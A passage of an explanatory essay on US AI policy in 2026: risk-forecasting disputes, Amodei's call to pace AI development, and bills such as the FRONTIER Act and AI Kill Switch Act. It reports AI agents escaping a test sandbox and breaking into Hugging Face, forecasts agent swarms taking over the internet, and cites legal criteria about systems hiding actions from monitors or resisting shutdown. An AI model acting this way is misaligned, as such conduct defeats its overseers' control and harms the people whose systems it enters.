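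Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to this kind of calculation in 2024, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids using physics and thousands of small impacts. Nobody has a comparable record or theory for AI catastrophes, so forecasters have to guess. In a tournament in late 2022, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts put it at 12% or more.

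Extinction would cost far more than $1 trillion, so the chance of a loss of at least that size must be higher than the chance of extinction. But the range of estimates shows how much the answer depends on whom a legislator believes:

| Chance of the loss | Net result if the rule cuts the chance by a tenth | Net result if it raises the chance by a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | −$1.62 billion | −$2.38 billion |
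| 2% | $0 | −$4 billion |
| 3% | +$1 billion | −$5 billion |
| 12% | +$10 billion | −$14 billion |

The last column matters because Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI could make a catastrophe more likely. If they are right about a particular rule, a high estimate of the danger makes that rule look worse. The costs and benefits also have to cover the same period. A rule that cost $2 billion every year from 2027 to 2100 would cost $148 billion in total, without adjusting for the timing of the payments. That is more than the $100 billion it would save even if the loss were otherwise certain.

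A forecaster's past record does not help much either in judging estimates of rare risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event and another who is identical except that she never gives a figure below 1%. The second forecaster could overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000, but under a common scoring rule it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that she was worse.

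*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, replies that people who avoid numbers still make estimates, only vaguer ones. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restrictions would probably increase the risk, so it is reasonable to ask by how much. As an example of forecasts that helped, the post cites Metaculus users, who put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% by 11 February 2022, while some commentators were still ruling it out. Russia invaded on 24 February. This shows that forecasts can be useful without a large set of similar cases, but forecasters of AI catastrophes have no past examples to learn from, whereas there have been many wars.

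Aryeh Englander, a reader of the newsletter then called AI Snake Oil, made the simpler objection that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that leaving AI unrestricted is safer. Even without an estimate, a legislature that rejects the $2 billion rule is acting as if the rule's benefits were worth less than its costs.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the two choices are not equal. They argue that a liberal government should not limit people's freedom on the basis of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions must justify their numbers. This is a serious argument about political legitimacy, but it cannot show that the risk is low. Drug laws reverse this burden by requiring a company to show that a medicine is safe before selling it. People who had no say in a company's decision to build a dangerous system could ask for the same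 protection.

A legislator doesn't always need an exact estimate. If a reporting rule cost $100 million and had the same effect on the risk, its break-even chance would be 0.1%, which is below even the superforecasters' median for extinction. A legislator can also be less certain about AI when a measure is useful for other reasons. If a $2 billion programme of pandemic defences saved an expected $1.5 billion from natural outbreaks, the AI risk would have to justify only the remaining $500 million, and the break-even chance would fall from 2% to 0.5%. A ban on open models is much harder to assess, because people disagree about what it would cost and whether it would raise or lower the risk.

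## The autumn 2026 dispute over slowing AI, and the bills in Congress

In the autumn of 2026 the argument over how far to restrict AI reached American voters and then Congress. The question had also been debated in 2023. That March, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and Gary Marcus signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the companies carried on. In May, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In June, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark debated Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell at the Munk Debate in Toronto, arguing that AI research poses an existential threat. About two-thirds of the audience agreed with Bengio and Tegmark before the debate,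 and slightly fewer did afterwards.

### How the dispute started again

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in early September 2026. He wrote on X that the developers of AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, replied that this was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Marcus (2026) quotes both posts in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*.

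The posts make different claims. Coxon was reporting what his colleagues believe, which he was in a good position to know. Hubinger was estimating the chance of something that has never happened, and his decade ends in 2036, not 2030. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, only about 4 percentage points of it would fall before the end of 2030. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had given a higher figure of one in four, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). But his figure was for a vaguer outcome, that things go "really, really badly", which could include disasters that most people survive.

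A few days after Coxon's post, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slowing the rate at which companies improve their models, for two reasons. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building the next AI. Amodei thinks this has sped up progress drastically since the summer. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of more skilled agents, with goals just as far from what their developers intended, could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

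Outsiders can't easily check the first reason, because the companies themselves measure how much AI contributes to their research. The second reason starts from a well-documented event, but its forecast also assumes that defenders won't improve as fast as the agents.

Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same continuing access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement that included China. Anthropic committed to the first step at once. He says a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world and researchers would have learned little by studying them. He argues that an extra year or two of research on existing models could now greatly reduce the danger.

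Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, but the US and Chinese governments, whose agreement mattered most, did not. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook".

### Four positions on limits and rules

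People's views on how capable AI is do not predict whether they want binding rules for its leading developers.

| | Wants binding rules | Opposes binding rules |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks current AI is limited | Marcus: unreliable systems already cause harm, and companies will not restrain themselves | LeCun: LLMs will not lead to human-level intelligence, and frontier rules would entrench the companies that ask for them |
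| Thinks current AI is powerful | Hinton, Bengio and Amodei: capabilities are growing faster than the means of controlling them | Trump: AI will decide which country leads, so the United States should not hold its companies back |

Marcus believes that superintelligence does not exist yet but will presumably arrive eventually. He also thinks people who predict extinction leave out a step, because a superintelligent machine that wanted to destroy humanity would still have to kill everyone, including people who fought back, and he has never seen a convincing account of how it would do so. This is a good objection to confident predictions of extinction by 2030. It is a much weaker objection to warnings about a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals, and Marcus does not use it to argue for leaving companies alone.

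Marcus (2026) argues for both regulation and liability in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*. The investors Joe Lonsdale and David Sacks (who became Trump's AI adviser in 2025) want companies to pay for the damage they cause and treat this as a reason not to regulate them. Marcus replies that aviation has both liability and safety rules. When Senator Josh Hawley suggested at a 2023 hearing that Congress could simply let people sue, Marcus warned that a lawsuit can take a decade and that nobody knew how some existing laws applied to AI. Hawley now supports both liability and regulation.

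Sacks is harder to place in the table than Trump. He has dismissed predictions of a sudden leap to superintelligence, but he regards AI as decisive in the competition with China. He accuses Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI" (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026), a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Amodei replied that the effect of regulation depends on its content.

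Trump's argument is consistent, because if AI will settle which country leads the world, a country that delays it risks falling behind. But the argument holds only if the country that builds the most powerful AI can control it, which Hinton and Bengio doubt. Amodei shares Trump's fear of losing to China. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would protect the American lead by restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment while the companies slow down. The fear of losing to China is also a weak reason to oppose rules that barely slow anyone, such as a duty to report accidents.

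### Who counts as an expert

Emily Bender, the linguist behind the octopus argument, objects that journalists treat the people who build AI as authorities on what it will do to society. In 2023, she and her co-authors on the stochastic parrots paper responded to the pause letter by saying that people already affected by AI systems should have a say in the rules. Marcus similarly thinks Coxon's technical work qualifies him to describe the mood inside the companies but not to predict the end of humanity.

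Bender is right that a career at Anthropic does not qualify someone to advise on every question about AI. An engineer who has seen a company's test environment can tell legislators whether it leaks, but they should ask virologists whether a leaked virus design could start a pandemic. Someone who has wrongly lost welfare payments knows things about automated decisions that neither engineers nor virologists do. Likewise, LeCun's prize-winning work on neural networks and Bender's work in linguistics do not make either critic an authority on war or disease. Legislators should not dismiss insiders altogether, though, because often only they know which warnings a company has ignored.

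### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Critics say that talk of extinction is advertising, since a product that could end the world must be worth a lot of money. They also allege regulatory capture, in which an industry gains influence over its own regulation and uses it against competitors. In 2023, LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting this, and Sacks has since accused Anthropic of it.

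The timing gives some support to the first accusation. Anthropic had confidentially filed draft paperwork to sell shares to the public, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Marcus says investors put in billions more every time someone predicts doom. LeCun, however, told Forlini that the warnings are "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Hubinger's admission that his employer has no plan for superintelligence is also hard to explain as marketing. Marcus and LeCun could both be partly right, since a claim that attracts investors may also frighten voters. In an AP-NORC poll that September, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

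One way to test the accusation of capture is to look at whom the proposed rules would burden. Anthropic based its draft bill on a framework that would cover developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research spending exceeds $1 billion. Anthropic is well above both thresholds, so the rules would apply to it, while most small companies would not be covered. Lawfare notes, however, that start-ups dispute that such thresholds spare them compliance costs.

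The spending test would also cover start-ups that train very large models with investors' money but have few sales, which California's SB 53 mostly exempts. People worried about safety would say this closes a loophole, while people worried about regulatory capture would say it burdens the only newcomers able to catch up. The rule is reasonable if the newcomer's model is as dangerous as the incumbent's.

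Coordinated slowing is more suspicious because the leaders keep their lead if every company slows down by the same amount. Amodei himself presents it as an advantage that developers would not lose their commercial position. Competition law normally forbids such agreements between rivals, and Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need the government's help. Hawley objected that AI executives were asking for an antitrust exemption as a reward for building dangerous products. Congress could avoid part of this problem by setting the limits itself instead of letting the companies negotiate them.

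The critics have interests too. LeCun runs AMI Labs, which competes with the LLM developers for money and researchers. Sacks invests in technology, and Trump sees AI as driving the stock market, according to the Associated Press. Marcus and Bender have published books that criticise the industry. LeCun says that many people who work on AI safety follow effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long worried about AI. He also says that Amodei is close to the movement, which Amodei plays down. These interests and connections may explain why someone first came to hold a view, but they aren't evidence about whether hundreds of agents could take over the internet. Nearly everyone in the dispute has something to gain, so dismissing people for that reason would leave a reader with hardly any sources.

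### What would allow the government to stop a model

Six executives signed the White House accord with Trump in September: Altman, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. It calls for internal and external safety audits at AI companies, but it is voluntary. Two bills in the House of Representatives and a draft that Anthropic has circulated privately would give the government power to intervene.

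| Proposal | Who is covered | What allows the government to stop a model | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The companies that signed | Nothing binding | The companies |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), as introduced | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for larger companies | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | The Secretary of Commerce |
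| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Companies that earn at least $500 million a year from systems with over $100 million in computing costs | An incident that has already happened, such as ten deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss of control | The Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Anthropic's draft | The largest developers | A near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

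All the numerical thresholds are far below extinction. A legislator who thinks Hubinger's estimate is absurd could still support any of these bills, because AI would not have to be superintelligent to cause 51 deaths.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Its duties increase with a company's size, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Anyone who trains a covered model would have to publish a report on it and report serious incidents. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit of whether it follows that framework. A developer above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to hire a licensed verifier to judge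 whether its precautions are good enough.

The text of U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines "good enough" as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Suppose a verifier expects $20 billion of benefits from a model and thinks the worst outcome would cost $1 trillion. The model passes if the probability of that outcome is below

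$20 billion / $1 trillion = 2%.

A verifier who put the probability at 0.4% would pass the model, and one who put it at 3% would fail it. The bill therefore relies on the kind of estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor consider too unreliable for policy. A developer could also justify more risk by promising more benefits. Regulators could reduce both problems by publishing standard assumptions for verifiers to use.

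The verifiers would have unusual legal protection. If a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue them only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct. The government could withdraw a careless verifier's licence, but that would not compensate victims. Firms probably need some protection to take on the work, but this much would leave careless ones with little liability.

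Under the Secretary's emergency powers, a first order could suspend a model's development, internal use or release for up to 45 days, and courts generally could not review it until a final order followed. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on fresh findings. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, or $450 million over 45 days. Anthropic's draft is much less strict. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before suspending a model, and that no other agency could suspend one.

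In June, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous AI (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Requiring a judge's approval fits that position, and it would make it harder for an administration to punish a company it dislikes, but also harder to stop Anthropic. The difference between these two procedures is among the most useful evidence on regulatory capture, because it shows a company asking for regulation in a form that limits the regulator.

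Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day. It would require companies to be able to cut off users and shut down their systems, and to report any incident within 15 days. The government could then order measures in proportion to what had happened. None of these provisions requires a forecast. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an order.

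The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would probably not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, because it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. A lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, but "other structured testing" has no such condition. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, which may explain the gap. The FRONTIER Act suits such a case better because it covers development and internal use and counts any loss of control as a reportable incident, whereas SB 53 counts it only if someone dies or is injured.

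Sceptics might also dispute some of the wording of the Kill Switch Act, which covers a system that pursues a goal its developer did not intend, or that conceals a "capability, intention, or action" from a monitor. A company could argue that a language model has no intentions, but it would have more trouble denying that the system took an action missing from the monitor's records. Congress could therefore drop the word "intention" without weakening the Act much.

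Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. They have proposed banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until a new agency exists. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), their criteria for superintelligence include speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without permission and continuing to run when people try to shut it down. Current systems already do the first to some extent, and OpenAI's agents did the second in July. The ban could therefore apply to systems that neither Marcus nor Amodei would call superintelligent, depending on how many of the criteria a system has to meet.

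### Whether federal law should replace state law

Preemption means that a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. A federal law can act as a ceiling, which bars states from demanding more than it does, or as a floor, which lets stricter state laws survive. If Congress gave companies ten days to report an incident and made that a ceiling, New York could no longer enforce its 72-hour deadline. If the ten days were a floor, New York could keep its deadline, but the federal one would replace California's 15-day deadline.

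Companies have tried for over a year to get a federal ceiling on state AI rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". His administration also opposed a Utah Republican's bill that resembled SB 53, calling it "unfixable", and the bill died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

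The industry's best argument is that state laws can contradict each other. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, cited laws that require websites to verify users' ages but limit the personal information they may keep to do so. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, also quotes the Utah bill's author, Doug Fiefia, who said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" and that states need to be able to respond to new risks. CCIA's claim that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035 is less persuasive. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much adoption would speed up.

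As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would prevent states from exceeding federal requirements on three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate how hospitals or employers use AI. An earlier draft by the same two sponsors would have blocked state laws on how developers build models, for three years. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the draft would have displaced California's law requiring summaries of training data and part of its law on watermarking AI content. In 2021, Bender and her co-authors had asked for documented training data and for research on watermarks. People who care mainly about present harms therefore had more to lose from the earlier draft than from the FRONTIER Act.

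On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that would make the federal rules a minimum for states instead of a maximum. This would please the states, but someone would have to decide which rules are stricter. A state might require better audits than Congress does but allow more time for reporting incidents, and it is unclear whether a court would compare the laws as a whole or one duty at a time.

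### Congress after the November elections

In November voters gave Democrats majorities in both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in the House.

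These majorities are not enough on their own to pass a law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need a two-thirds majority to override him, which means up to 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Republican support is uncertain even for the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not signed on to Trahan's changes and that she might go ahead without him.

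In late November the Kill Switch Act was still in committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their leadership, wanted a vote before the old Congress ended on 3 January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Any bill not passed by then has to start again. By 4 December lawmakers had not agreed on preemption or on what a final law should contain.

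Amodei had meanwhile proposed principles for a broader law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. He asks for risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and some way of pacing the frontier. He rejects a complete pause because he thinks authoritarian states would then build the most powerful AI first.

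### Which provisions would make sense if the sceptics are right

Even if LeCun and Marcus are right that LLMs are unreliable and will never become superintelligent, liability would still make sense, because a company should pay for a break-in by its agents whether they are highly capable or just badly supervised. Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy have a bill that would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the companies that build or run them.

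Incident reports would be at least as useful, since people learn about an unreliable machine mainly from its failures. But they would have to cover smaller failures than these bills do. An AI system in a hospital that gave 12 patients the wrong dose, each in a separate incident, would not meet a threshold of 50 casualties in a single incident.

A way to shut down a system is also useful for any system that might malfunction. The Kill Switch Act sensibly directs the government to consider the danger that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, because a hospital that relies on a faulty system may be worse off if it is suddenly shut down. One option the bill mentions is switching to a backup or an earlier version.

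LeCun's own account of the Hugging Face break-in supports audits. If companies build insecure sandboxes because they do not understand cybersecurity, someone who does should inspect them. The case for the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers is weaker, because they would spend much of their time estimating the odds of disasters that, on this assumption, current systems could seldom cause. Emergency orders would also rarely be necessary. The power to issue them would do little harm if officials used it only in emergencies, but a mistaken or politically motivated order could stop a useful product for 45 days.

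The case for limiting the pace of progress depends most on who is right. If LLMs can't improve themselves without people, a ban on self-improvement would forbid something that can't happen, and would mainly create paperwork. A general limit on how fast companies may improve their models would do more harm, since it would delay better medical software and more reliable coding tools without preventing a catastrophe. Marcus could still want the delay to give companies time to fix the systems they have already sold, but a rule requiring those fixes would achieve this more directly.
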